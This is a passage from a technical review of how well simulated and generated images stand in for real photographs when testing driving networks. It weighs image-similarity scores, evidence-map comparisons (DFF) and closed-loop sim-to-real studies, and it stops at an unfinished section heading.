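Three of the 13 image scores rate a whole set of images: the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) and the Inception Score. FID and KID compare similar features with different formulas. The Inception Score rates the clarity and variety of the generated images without using real ones. The table shows how each correlated with the three measures of behaviour.

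| Task and measure of behaviour | FID | KID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detection, prediction error | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Vehicle detection, confidence | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Vehicle detection, attention error | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Lane keeping, prediction error | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Lane keeping, confidence | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Lane keeping, attention error | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

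FID tracked behaviour well in lane keeping but poorly in vehicle detection, while KID tracked it moderately well in both. However, each correlation is calculated from only six averages, one per generator. With so few points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the two values of 0.86 do. Lambertenghi and Stocco count several weaker ones as significant, including the 0.41 between the Inception Score and detection error.

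If the difference between the tasks is real, the content of the images may explain it. A picture of the indoor track contains little besides the floor and the lane lines, so a generator that is better overall probably draws better lines too. In a street scene, the cars may fill only a small part of the image. A generator can then improve its FID score by drawing better trees and sky while still smearing the cars, because FID is calculated from the whole image.

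The other ten scores compare one image with another, so Lambertenghi and Stocco could correlate them with behaviour across scenes for each generator. No correlation was stronger than about 0.45, which corresponds to a fifth of the variation, and some changed sign between combinations of task and generator. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, for example, rises as the pixel differences between two images shrink. In lane keeping with CycleGAN images, its correlation with prediction error was between −0.33 and −0.45, so closer images went with smaller errors. In vehicle detection with pix2pix images, the correlation was between 0.30 and 0.35, so closer images went with larger errors. Accurate pixels may not have caused those errors, since an open road with one distant car may be easy to reproduce almost everywhere except at the car.

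### Scoring only what the task needs

For each task, Lambertenghi and Stocco then trained a segmentation network on the task's images to label every pixel as road, vehicle, sky and so on. They used the labels to score how much of a scene's content the translation had changed. When they counted all the classes, the score's correlation with prediction error remained weak, from −0.09 to 0.26 in vehicle detection and from 0.13 to 0.20 in lane keeping. Counting only vehicles raised the correlation in vehicle detection to between 0.15 and 0.57, and counting only the road raised it in lane keeping to between 0.31 and 0.44.

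Both versions use a network tuned to the task, so tuning alone does not explain the improvement. Most of it came from ignoring everything except the one class the task depends on. The resulting score resembles safety-aware fidelity, but uses a separate network, instead of the system under test, to evaluate the image. It still leaves most of the variation in errors unexplained. In vehicle detection, its correlation with attention error was negative for all six generators, so a score that helps predict a system's outputs may provide little information about what the system attends to.

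### The same renderings, three different results

Newer generators produce much better images than pix2pix, but whether those images produce the same outputs as real ones still depends on the system being tested. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) used neural rendering, in which a network learns a scene from recordings and can then draw it from other viewpoints. They ran three object detectors on photographs from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and on renderings from the same viewpoints. The 111 scenes were all in daylight without heavy rain, because the renderer could not handle lens flare or spray.

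The measure of agreement is the average of two scores, one for each image, with the detections on the other image treated as the correct answers. A score of 100 means the detections are identical.

| Detector | Agreement | Average precision, photographs | Average precision, renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 46.3 | 32.2% | 13.5% |
| PETR | 55.4 | 38.6% | 20.2% |
| BEVFormer | 76.6 | 38.4% | 29.1% |

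All three detectors received the same renderings, so any measure of input fidelity would be the same for each, but their agreement differed by up to 30 points. PETR and BEVFormer performed almost equally well on photographs, so a tester could not have told from results on real data which of them was safe to evaluate on the renderings.

For a single detector, however, realism did matter. BEVFormer's agreement was higher in scenes with better renderings, and Lindström and colleagues found that it was most clearly related to FID and the perceptual distance LPIPS, and less so to scores based on pixel differences. Training the detectors further on rendered images also raised agreement, to 58.7 for FCOS3D and 70.7 for PETR. But this retraining changes the system, so the results apply to the original release only if its developers adopt the retrained version.

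The link between realism and matching outputs is even less regular for diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. In *Mechanism Parity*, Safaei and colleagues trained ten diffusion generators to imitate Virtual KITTI and compared three driving networks' outputs on 96 generated images with their outputs on the matching photographs. The generator whose images were closest to the Virtual KITTI originals (structural similarity 0.59) had the lowest agreement on which part of the road was drivable (0.38). The highest agreement (0.58) came from a generator with a structural similarity of 0.25, one of three that the researchers class as visual failures.

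Rank correlations summarise the pattern. They range from −1 to 1 and show how closely two measures agree on the order of the same items. The second column gives the correlations for all ten generators, ranked by the published averages, and the third leaves out the three visual failures.

| Output | Similarity and agreement, all ten generators | Without the visual failures |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | 0.59 | −0.18 |
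| Drivable area | −0.84 | −0.79 |

A badly broken image did reduce agreement on steering, but among the seven usable generators greater similarity brought no benefit. The reversal for the drivable area is harder to explain. When an image is unclear, the network may mark a typical road shape, which would overlap with the correct area in many scenes. Training may also play a part, since the generator with the most similar images was the only one that Safaei and colleagues trained without feedback from the driving networks. They measured similarity to the Virtual KITTI image and agreement with the photograph, so their results show that imitating a simulator well does not make a generated image a better substitute for reality. Greater similarity to the photographs could still help.

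### Where realism helped

The clearest benefit of realistic images appeared in a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it observes next. Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, rebuilt 450 metres of a residential street in Munich in CARLA and let DAVE-2 steer a simulated car along it at 20 km/h. The car failed after about a fifth of the route in all three runs with CARLA's own images, but finished all three runs with Gaussian splatting images based on the recorded footage, as the real car had done. The more realistic images reduced FID from 245.9 to 37.7 and LPIPS from 0.757 to 0.488.

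A tester using the plain simulator would have spent time on a false alarm. But the simulated drives with the better images did not match the real ones exactly. Jannussi and colleagues defined a driving corridor from the real runs, and the simulated car was outside it at 67.3% of recorded positions, by about half a metre on average. Its steering was also smoother than the real car's. The experiment covered one street, one network and three runs for each condition, so it cannot show how much realism is enough.

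In a closed-loop test, *RECAST* (2026) kept the planner fixed and changed only how the simulator drew another vehicle. The outcomes differed, even though the collision check used boxes of the same size for every version of the vehicle. Appearance alone can therefore affect whether a planner seems to drive safely, but without a real run for comparison, the test can't show which version is right.

Other studies found that visible errors in images can have little effect on planning. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a driving system trained only on real images. When renderings replaced the photographs, the system's score for mapping its surroundings fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its score for path planning fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. These renderings could therefore be acceptable for testing planning but not perception. The scores are averages, so the plans from real and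 rendered images could still differ in some scenes.

*RealEngine* (2025) compares the scores scene by scene and reports a gap of about 1% between plans made from real and simulated images. However, it includes only scenes with a planning score above zero, and scores of this type can fall to zero when a plan leads to a collision or leaves the road. If only one of a scene's two plans fails this way, the formula gives a gap of 100%. Leaving out such scenes would remove the disagreements that matter most in a safety test.

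### Outputs without any image

A simulator can also match outputs without producing an image. In *FlowSim*, Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026) predict the internal features that a driving system would compute from the next camera image, and pass them straight to its later layers. They judge the result only by how closely the system's outputs match those for real images. When they predicted features half a second ahead for a system called TransFuser, its planned path differed from the real one by 0.38 metres on average, compared with 0.61 metres for rendered images.

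With another system, UniAD, FlowSim did worse than two image-based simulators over the same half second, differing from the real plan by 0.53 metres compared with about 0.3 for the other two. At four seconds, FlowSim (0.66 metres) was better than one of them (0.99) and slightly worse than the other (0.61). Wu and colleagues also have to train a new simulator for each driving system. Because their method skips the layers that process the camera image, it cannot be used to test how those layers would handle an unfamiliar kind of glare.

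### What human judgement adds

People's impressions are a poor guide to these differences. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), people rated the naturalness of 150 simulated and 150 real road images almost equally, at 3.89 and 3.98. Lane detectors trained on one kind of image also lost little accuracy on the other. This test compares overall accuracy on different scenes, so it does not show whether a detector makes the same mistakes on matching images.

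A system can score lower on synthetic images even when they look real. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) tested models that answer questions about street scenes, using 50 photographs and 50 photorealistic synthetic images. Every model had lower agreement scores on the synthetic images, which may be partly because the two sets show different scenes. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so a test set can be good enough for choosing between models even if it gives them all the wrong scores.

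Classifiers can also respond too strongly to generated images. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) compared four ImageNet classifiers' responses to photographs and diffusion-generated images of the same 50 classes. The responses overlapped heavily, but the median was slightly higher for the generated images. If a generator tends to draw typical examples of a class, a test based on its images will be somewhat too easy.

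### When to use input similarity

A tester who has the system, the synthetic image and the matching photograph can check whether the outputs agree by running the system on both images. This requires no labels or image similarity score. A similarity score is useful for predicting agreement when the system or one of the images is missing.

A company that sells a simulator, or a group that publishes a test set for many future systems, cannot measure output fidelity for all of them. Input fidelity does not depend on the system, so it is a reasonable basis for a first choice between generators. The results from Munich and the visual failures among the diffusion generators suggest that it can catch large defects. A small difference in similarity score is a much weaker reason to prefer one generator, and the buyer still has to check output fidelity once there is a system to run.

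Sometimes there is no matching photograph, as when a simulated car leaves the recorded route. FID can still compare the new views with real images as a group. Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual cameras sideways and ran a version of BEVFormer they had fine-tuned on images with imitation rendering errors. A two-metre shift raised FID from 52.0 to 95.7 and lowered agreement from 77.4 to 59.5. They suggest using this relationship to decide how far a simulated car may stray from its recorded route. Some of the lost agreement may be due to the new viewpoint rather than poor rendering, since a shift can hide one car behind another. The relationship also has to be measured again for each detector, because FCOS3D lost far more agreement than BEVFormer on the same images.

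## Do the same outputs rest on the same evidence?

Matching outputs can rest on different evidence, as in the example of the pedestrian and the road sign. The Warwick group has tried to measure such differences in three papers, comparing KITTI photographs with Virtual KITTI 2 or with generated images in its style. All three test a small steering network and the drivable-area and lane-line outputs of YOLOP, a larger network.

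### Searching for the smallest change

The two papers from late 2026 estimate decisive evidence with a version of the counterfactual search described earlier. Let x be the image as the network receives it, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and let x′ be an altered copy. In the November version, Safaei and colleagues minimise

[s(x′) − t]² + w × mean|x′ − x| + 0.001 × TV(x′).

Here, s is the output expressed as one number. For the steering network it is the steering value, and for YOLOP it is the probability that a pixel is drivable or part of a lane line, averaged over all pixels. The target t is 0.1 away from the output for the original image, and w sets the penalty for large changes. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle.

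The search starts from the original image and takes 80 steps for steering and 60 for YOLOP. The weight w is 0.1 for the first half and then rises to 0.5 for steering and 0.3 for YOLOP, so the search first shifts the output and then reduces the change to the image. Safaei and colleagues keep the altered image with the smallest average change among those that achieve at least 80% of the intended shift. If none does, they keep the one that shifts the output most. The evidence map shows how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three colour channels.

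To compare two maps, they average each one within the cells of a 16 × 16 grid and take the mean squared difference between corresponding cells. The result is the pair's decisive-feature fidelity (DFF). DFF can be tiny even when the evidence has changed completely, as in the earlier example with a thousand features. For the steering network, each cell covers about 12 by 4 pixels, which hides slight misalignments but also merges small objects that are close together. On a subsample of 36 pairs, grids from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 gave nearly the same correlations between DFF and output agreement.

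The group's first study, published online in December 2025, used a different estimator. It searched for parts of the image to mask and fill in again, and averaged the masks over several random starts. The 90th percentile of its distances ranged from 0.06 to 0.58 across systems, while the November averages are all below 0.0004. The two sets of numbers are therefore not comparable, and a result may differ between the papers because of the estimator. Even within one paper, DFF values for different systems are on different scales.

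### Roads, signs and sky

An engineer cannot tell from the distance between two maps which part of the simulator to fix, so in October 2026 Safaei and colleagues introduced a concept version, C-DFF. A separate segmentation network labels each image with 19 classes, such as road, sky, pole and traffic sign. The method then averages the evidence map over the cells of each class, which gives 19 numbers per image. C-DFF is the mean squared difference between the numbers for the real image and those for the synthetic one. The signed differences show which classes the system relies on more or less in the synthetic image.

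Averaging by class can hide a change within a class. Lane markings count as road in this scheme, so a network that switches from relying on a lane line to relying on a shadow on the asphalt may keep the same road average. Averages are also noisy for classes that fill only a few cells. In one pair that Safaei and colleagues examine closely, the largest gain was for "rider", a class with very few cells.

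The steering network relied more on terrain (+0.0097), walls (+0.0094) and sky (+0.0076) in the Virtual KITTI images than in the photographs, and less on traffic signs (−0.0090) and trucks (−0.0062). For the YOLOP outputs, no reported increase exceeded 0.003. However, many of the steering searches failed to reach their target output. In a check of 50 synthetic images, the median distance from the target was 0.404, far above the tolerance of 0.08 that Safaei and colleagues set. At least half of these maps therefore show a change that did not have its intended effect. The median YOLOP search ended well within the tolerance.

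The November results, on images from diffusion generators, differed from October's. Poles, terrain, traffic lights and vegetation lost weight in the generated images, while the gains for sky, buildings and fences were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In October, terrain had been the steering network's largest gain. Either the new images or the revised rule for choosing a map could explain the reversal. Three of the ten generators had also been trained with a penalty on evidence in the sky, vegetation, buildings and terrain, which may account for some of the shifts.

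### The first measurements

DFF is a distance, so if a system gave matching outputs mainly when it used matching evidence, output agreement would have a strongly negative rank correlation with DFF. In the first study, which drew on 2,126 pairs, the correlations on held-out images were weak: −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for the drivable area and 0.13 for lane lines. The 95% confidence intervals, such as −0.40 to −0.01 for steering, are about as wide as 100 independent pairs would give, so moderate correlations are still possible.

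The study's clearest example of matching outputs with different evidence is one pair of images, a photograph and a Virtual KITTI image. Before calibration, the drivable areas that YOLOP marked in the two images overlapped by 98.3%. Calibrating the generator to make the outputs agree raised the overlap to 99.6%. This reduced the output loss (one minus the overlap) by 74%, but DFF rose by 16%, from 0.541 to 0.630.

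Calibrating for evidence as well gave the same overlap and a DFF of 0.577, lower than 0.630 but still higher than before any calibration. On the same pair, the calibration meant to make the steering outputs agree increased the gap between them from 1.4 to 36 degrees. The example shows that output agreement and DFF can move in opposite directions, but one pair is not enough to tell how often they do.

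On the held-out images, calibrating for evidence reduced the average DFF by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for the drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. The outputs also agreed more, and the images looked more like the photographs. The better images may account for part of the reduction in DFF. For lane lines, calibrating for outputs alone reduced DFF slightly more than calibrating for evidence.

### Ten generators and 96 pairs

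In November 2026, Safaei and colleagues repeated the comparison using the ten diffusion generators whose image quality and output agreement had been irregularly related. The baseline generator had been trained only to reproduce Virtual KITTI images. Three others had also been trained to match the systems' outputs, three to reduce DFF and three to reduce C-DFF. Each group of three had one generator for each system. The 96 pairs came from three scenes, with 54 from a single scene.

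This gives 960 comparisons per system, but the ten that share a photograph are not independent, so the confidence intervals for the main correlations use the 96 photographs as the units. The table also includes a check on 60 pairs from two scenes absent from the generators' training data. The last row uses plain gradient maps instead of counterfactual ones.

| Rank correlation between output agreement and evidence distance | Steering | Drivable area | Lane lines |
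|---|---|---|---|
| First study, Virtual KITTI images | −0.21 | −0.09 | 0.13 |
| Ten generators, 96 pairs | 0.22 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Without the three visual failures | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Two held-out scenes | −0.07 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Two held-out scenes, gradient maps | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.29 |

The steering correlation of 0.22 has the opposite sign to the one expected: when the steering values were closer, the evidence tended to differ more. Its interval, 0.10 to 0.34, excludes zero, and the correlation gets stronger when the three generators with broken images are removed. But it disappears in the held-out scenes, so it may be peculiar to the first three scenes. The intervals are −0.26 to −0.01 for the drivable-area system and −0.19 to 0.02 for the lane-line system.

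Other measures of fidelity did little better at predicting DFF. Correlations with DFF were no stronger than 0.22 for the perceptual distance LPIPS and 0.20 for the distance between the network's internal activations. Structural similarity had a moderate correlation with DFF for the drivable area in the held-out scenes (−0.41), where the network tended to rely on more similar evidence when images were closer to their Virtual KITTI originals.

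These correlations are limited evidence about matching outputs, because most of the outputs did not match. On the exponential scale that the first study also used, the average steering score of 0.32 implies an average difference of at least 0.23 radians, or about 13 degrees. The average overlap for the drivable area was 0.45, and the average lane-line score was 0.12 out of 1. The benchmark therefore mostly shows how evidence varies between pairs with poor and mediocre output agreement.

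### Counting the disagreements

Safaei and colleagues also counted the cases in which an image seemed faithful but the system relied on different evidence than it did for the original. For each system, they ranked the images by apparent fidelity, which combines similarity to the Virtual KITTI original with output agreement, and by evidence mismatch, using the worse of the ranks for DFF and C-DFF. Of the 2,880 combinations of system, generator and pair, 426 (14.8%) had both high apparent fidelity and high mismatch: 163 for steering, 116 for the drivable area and 147 for lane lines.

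If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce 13.5%, or about 389 cases, so a measure of evidence that returned random numbers would have flagged about nine-tenths as many cases as the real one did. The excess of 37 cases is statistically significant in a test that shuffles the ranks (p < 0.001). The shuffled results ranged only from 12.6% to 14.3%, about the range expected if all 2,880 rows were independent. But the rows share 96 photographs, so the test probably overstates the significance. Safaei and colleagues rejected an earlier shuffling test of the correlations for this reason.

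"High" apparent fidelity is also relative to the other images. The lane-line example had an output score of only 0.20, which counts as high because the average was 0.12. The steering and drivable-area examples are more convincing, with scores of 0.94 and 0.83. In both, the outputs largely agreed while the evidence map moved to other parts of the scene. An engineer can inspect such cases one by one, even if their total number is hard to interpret.

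### Calibration without a benefit

The calibration gain from the first study did not recur. None of the nine specially trained generators had a significantly lower DFF or C-DFF than the baseline for any system. For steering and lane lines, even the best of the nine was slightly worse than the baseline on average. The generator trained to reduce the steering network's DFF averaged 0.000336, 41% higher than the baseline's 0.000238, and its images were among the visual failures.

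With 96 pairs, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The largest improvement was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the intervals extend up to about a quarter of a standard deviation on either side. Safaei and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the first study adjusted a generator's settings while the second retrained its weights, and because the second used a stricter set of pairs. The estimator had also changed. During training, they had to use a shorter search with a larger output target, so the training measure differed slightly from the one later used to evaluate the generators.

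### A network that reads a patch

A weak correlation does not show that DFF responds when the evidence changes. Ordinary photographs cannot test this because, as Domeniconi and colleagues point out, nobody knows in advance which evidence a trained network uses. Researchers can plant a cue and link it to the correct answer, but *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that a network may ignore the cue, so they also have to check whether the network uses it.

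Safaei and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the steering network on images with a small patch at the top left. For one copy, only the brightness of the patch indicated the correct steering value, and for the other, only the road did. They then confirmed that each copy had learned to use the intended cue. The first copy's output correlated at 0.99 with the value encoded in the patch and hardly changed when the road did. The second copy's output correlated at 0.92 with that of the original network.

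In 60 new frames, the patch encoded the original network's prediction, so that all three networks would steer roughly the same way.

| | Copy that uses the patch | Copy that uses the road | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map inside the patch, relative to chance | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Output agreement with the original | 0.66 | 0.66 | |
| DFF from the original | 0.00049 | 0.00023 | |

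Output agreement was 0.66 for both copies, but DFF was 2.1 times as high for the one that used the patch. An agreement score of 0.66 is far from perfect, as it implies an average difference of at least 4.8 degrees, but the comparison is still the best evidence that the method can detect a steering network that gives the right output for the wrong reason.

The maps were diffuse. The patch covers 4.9% of the frame, so 3.5 times chance means only about 17% of the map was inside it. The other 83% marked areas that this copy had learned to ignore in normal images. The search method, Adam, may be partly responsible. It divides each pixel's step by the size of that pixel's gradient, so the first step changes nearly every pixel by about the same amount, however little that pixel affects the output. Later steps can undo the unnecessary changes only if the search keeps finding smaller changes that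 still shift the output.

The control also provides a rough scale for the benchmark. The original network and the copy that uses the road should rely on similar evidence, yet their DFF was 0.00023. The average DFF between photographs and the baseline generator's images was almost the same, at 0.00024, and the three visual failures averaged 0.00034 to 0.00036. These values are not strictly comparable, because the control compares two networks on one image while the benchmark compares one network on two images, but a DFF of this size may be mostly background noise.

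The same experiment did not work for YOLOP, and the support for its outputs is weaker. Adding an increasingly strong cue to the synthetic images raised DFF for all three systems, but any change to an image can do that. When Safaei and colleagues randomised the networks' weights, the steering map's rank correlation with the original map fell to 0.56, so the map depends substantially on what the network has learned. The YOLOP maps became almost constant, so there was no meaningful correlation to report. A preliminary attempt to plant a shortcut in the synthetic images themselves, which is closest to the problem testers face, produced no significant response. The team attributes this to its simplified method of planting the shortcut.

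### A real difference or a noisy measure?

The weak correlations could mean that systems often reach similar outputs from different evidence, or that DFF measures the evidence badly. Safaei and colleagues ran the search five times per frame from slightly different starting points, and the rank correlations between the resulting maps averaged 0.82 for steering and more than 0.9 for the YOLOP outputs. This consistency does not show which explanation is right, because a method can repeat the same error on every run.

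Comparing it with another method is more informative. On the held-out scenes, distances computed from counterfactual maps and those computed from gradient maps had a rank correlation of 0.87 for the drivable area, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines.

A simple model shows how much such noise could hide. Suppose each measured distance is the true distance plus an unrelated error, and the two methods are equally accurate. If each has a correlation of q with the truth, their correlation with each other is q². For steering, q is then √0.13, or about 0.36. Even if output agreement determined the true distance perfectly, the measured correlation would be only −0.36, and a true correlation of −0.5 would appear as −0.18. The steering results therefore cannot rule out a moderate relationship. (The formula applies to ordinary correlations and is only a rough guide for ranks.)

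For the drivable area, q is 0.93, so random error would barely weaken the correlation. The measured correlations of −0.05 and −0.12 therefore suggest that output agreement reveals little about the evidence. But both methods use the gradients of the same network and may share errors. Safaei and colleagues found that DFF for this system mainly reflects the size of the change to the image, not its location. Measuring location alone left the correlations almost unchanged.

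The model does not hold for lane lines. Dividing the measured correlations by q (about 0.33) gives −0.06 with counterfactual maps and −0.89 with gradient maps. Two equally accurate measures of the same thing should not differ this much, so at least one is probably measuring something else.

None of the three systems has passed both checks. The planted-patch control worked for steering, but the two explanation methods disagree there. The methods agree on the drivable area, which has no planted-patch control.

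### Thresholds that most pairs pass

The group's percentile cutoffs are defined so that most of the calibration pairs pass, and the November results show that a pass can therefore mean little. For one of the generators with broken images, 91.7% of the steering comparisons passed at the 95th percentile and 61.5% at the 75th. For the most stable generator, the figures were 99.0% and 86.5%.

Such a cutoff also depends on the scenes used to set it. In the October paper, the 90th percentile of C-DFF for the drivable area was 0.000399 in the three calibration scenes and 0.000167 in the two new ones. As a result, 97% of the new pairs passed a cutoff meant to admit 90%. The higher pass rate reflects the difficulty of the calibration scenes as much as the fidelity of the new images.

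The patch experiment suggests a better way to choose a cutoff for the steering network, because it gives one distance for similar evidence and another for evidence known to be different. A tester would need to check how much the two sets of distances overlap across frames. Choosing a cutoff for YOLOP would first require a working control.

### Checks by other groups

No group outside the Warwick collaboration appears to have replicated the DFF measurements. Other groups have compared explanations of real and synthetic inputs, but usually for a different purpose.

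The most developed alternative starts from failures on real images. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, studied networks that estimate a driver's head position and facial landmarks. They made heatmaps of the networks' internal layers for the real images that caused errors, and grouped images with similar heatmaps. They then searched for simulator settings that produced varied images belonging to the same group. A program compared the simulated failures with similar images that the network handled correctly, and derived rules describing the failures, such as "head turned by more than 60 degrees and light from above 45 degrees".

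The rules identified conditions in which accuracy fell by up to 80%, and retraining on images generated from the rules raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. Similar explanations can therefore help a simulator reproduce known kinds of failure. But the method needs real failures to start from, and the accuracy gain from retraining is only indirect evidence that a simulated test result would hold on the road.

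Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small robot car entirely in simulation. They used DeepLIFT maps to decide which parts of each image to protect while they altered textures and lighting elsewhere. On real tracks, the car travelled farther than cars trained in the usual way, especially against cluttered backgrounds, and the evidence shown in its maps was more consistent between simulation and reality. But the altered images could have improved both the driving and the maps, so the experiment does not show that comparing maps would predict how well a given system transfers to the real world.

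*Unreal Robotics Lab* (2025) compares heatmaps from two image networks on real scenes and handmade simulations of them. The maps looked similar, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the important objects remain recognisable. It measures the similarity of the images for only three scenes. For tabular data, researchers have compared which columns matter most to a model trained on real records and to another trained on synthetic ones, as *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) describes. This comparison tests whether a new model would learn the same things from synthetic data, but it doesn't directly test how one fixed model responds to both kinds of data.

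A tester does not need pixel maps for systems that receive a list of objects. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) examines a driving planner of this kind in CARLA. It uses counterfactual analysis to identify the objects that influence the car's driving, then tests whether the planner's attention weights, a popular shortcut for explaining such networks, pick out the same objects. A tester could also compare real and simulated scenes object by object, which would make a change in evidence much easier to interpret than a difference between two pixel maps.

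### From matching evidence to matching verdicts

None of the three DFF papers tests whether a low DFF predicts that a simulated pass or failure would also occur in reality. Safaei and colleagues recommend treating a high DFF as a possible reason to block or investigate a synthetic test, but not taking a low DFF as evidence that the test's result will transfer to reality.

*Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021) describes a more direct check for a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. A generator turns the label maps of real photographs into synthetic images. If the network's results on the photographs and the synthetic images are strongly correlated, testers have some basis for trusting the same generator when it produces images of new scenes from a simulator's label maps. The check compares outputs and assumes that the correlation will hold for the new scenes.

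DFF is supposed to help with that assumption. Altering scenes, as suggested earlier for choosing an evidence tolerance, would also test whether it does. If it does, then among pairs with equally good output agreement, the outputs should diverge more often after the alteration where DFF was high. Altering the scenes would take more work than computing DFF. The maps for all 96 pairs, ten generators and three systems took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor, while the altered photographs would have to be staged on a real road or edited convincingly by hand.

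## Simulated results compared with physical runs

The most direct way to check whether a simulated test result holds in the physical world is to run the same system in both settings and compare the results. These experiments compare whole runs rather than single images. A difference too small to matter on one image can grow over a run until a car leaves its lane.

### How small errors grow

In offline testing, a tester runs a steering network on a recorded drive and compares its steering angles with the human driver's. The network's angles do not affect the recording, which always shows the road from where the human drove. In a closed-loop test, the simulator applies each angle, moves the car and renders the next image from the new position.

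The same average error offline can be harmless or dangerous in a closed loop. For example, two networks can both have an average steering error of 1 degree. If one always steers too far to the left and never corrects, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres drifts 1.5 metres sideways within about 22 metres. If the other's error alternates between left and right from one frame to the next, the car goes almost straight.

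Much depends on whether the network steers back after a drift. In a simplified model, let yₙ be the car's distance from the lane centre at step n, with

yₙ₊₁ = k yₙ + b,

where k is the share of the distance that remains after the network's correction, and b is a new error at every step. If k is between 0 and 1, the distance settles at b / (1 − k). With b = 1 cm and k = 0.9 in the simulator, the car ends up 10 cm off centre. If the network corrects less strongly on real images, with k = 0.99, it ends up a metre off centre. Yet when the car is 10 cm from the centre, the two corrections differ by only 9 mm per step. At k = 1.01 the network steers slightly the wrong way, and a car that starts in the centre is more than 1.5 metres away after 93 steps, or less than five seconds at 20 images per second.

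### Recorded tests and driven tests

Haq and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, set up offline and online (closed-loop) tests for three public steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. Offline, they measured the average steering-angle error. Online, they measured the car's largest distance from the lane centre and treated 1.5 metres as leaving the lane.

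Haq and colleagues also checked whether simulated recordings give the same offline errors as real ones. They could pair 92 of 100 random simulated drives with a stretch of real recording whose steering angles differed by no more than 2.5 degrees on average. The average errors on the two recordings were within 2.5 degrees of each other in 95.6% of pairs for Autumn, 96.7% for Komanda and 66.3% for Chauffeur. In all the remaining pairs for Chauffeur, the error was larger on the simulated images, so a tester would get false alarms. Haq and colleagues conclude that simulated recordings are a reliable alternative to real ones.

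However, the limit of 2.5 degrees is generous. On the full real recording, the average errors were about 0.9 degrees for Autumn, 1.4 for Chauffeur and 1.0 for Komanda, so Autumn's error could almost quadruple in the simulator and still count as consistent.

Even close agreement offline would not show how the car would drive. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) cite earlier comparisons of offline and closed-loop tests, which found that offline error is a poor estimate of performance in the field. They say this is because nobody can trace how small individual errors lead to a failure.

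### A small car on a real track

Stocco and colleagues compared a one-sixteenth-scale physical car with a simulation of it. Three lane-keeping networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch) drove both cars on a closed track without traffic. The researchers matched the simulated camera to the real one and calibrated the physical steering so that the same command turned the wheels of both cars by the same angle.

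The steering angles in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable overall, but the cars followed different paths. The networks' uncertainty also differed. The researchers measured it by randomly switching off parts of a network and recording how much its answer varied. Some of the difference in paths may come from the measurement, because the physical car does not record its position. The researchers estimated it from camera images, using a network trained on simulator images that CycleGAN had made to look real.

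They then ran 642 simulations with corrupted images or adversarial attacks. Corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures in the physical car than in the simulator, so the simulated passes gave false confidence. Adversarial attacks, however, worked much better on simulated images, and the failures they caused there did not correlate with failures on the real track. Making the simulator harsher or more lenient overall could not correct both errors, because it was too lenient about corrupted images and too harsh about adversarial attacks.

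The simulator still helped in deciding what to test. Physical failures were more likely where the networks were uncertain in simulation, and Stocco and colleagues report that using this uncertainty to choose tests could halve the number of physical runs.

### Judging a simulator by its rankings

Robot developers often use a simulator to choose between versions of a control policy, the network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. For this purpose, the simulator only needs to rank the policies correctly, even if their scores are inaccurate.

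*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) traces the idea of measuring how well simulated results predict real ones to 2020 work by Kadian, Truong and colleagues. That work showed that good results in a simulator do not necessarily carry over to the real world, and that researchers should establish a simulator's usefulness with paired simulated and real measurements instead of assuming it from realistic images. The usual measure is the correlation between policies' simulated and real success rates. In 2024, the SIMPLER project applied the approach to robot arms. It built simulated copies of real set-ups for policies trained on real data, and identified differences in appearance and control as the main obstacles.

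SIMPLER also introduced the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which takes into account how much a wrong ranking costs. For every pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, it takes the difference between their real success rates. Each policy keeps its largest such difference, or 0 if it has none, and the MMRV is the average over all policies. Lower is better. Here is an example with three policies:

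| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The simulator ranks Z correctly but puts Y above X, although X's real success rate is 0.8 and Y's is 0.6. The MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or 0.133. If X's real success rate were 0.61, the mistake would hardly matter and the MMRV would fall to 0.007, but the rank correlation would stay at 0.5.

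The measure does not reflect that the simulated rates are far too low. It can also give a useless simulator a good score when the policies are nearly equal. If three policies have real success rates of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, a simulator that reverses their order still gets an MMRV of 0.017. A reader therefore needs to know how far apart the real success rates are.

### Three simulators and five policies

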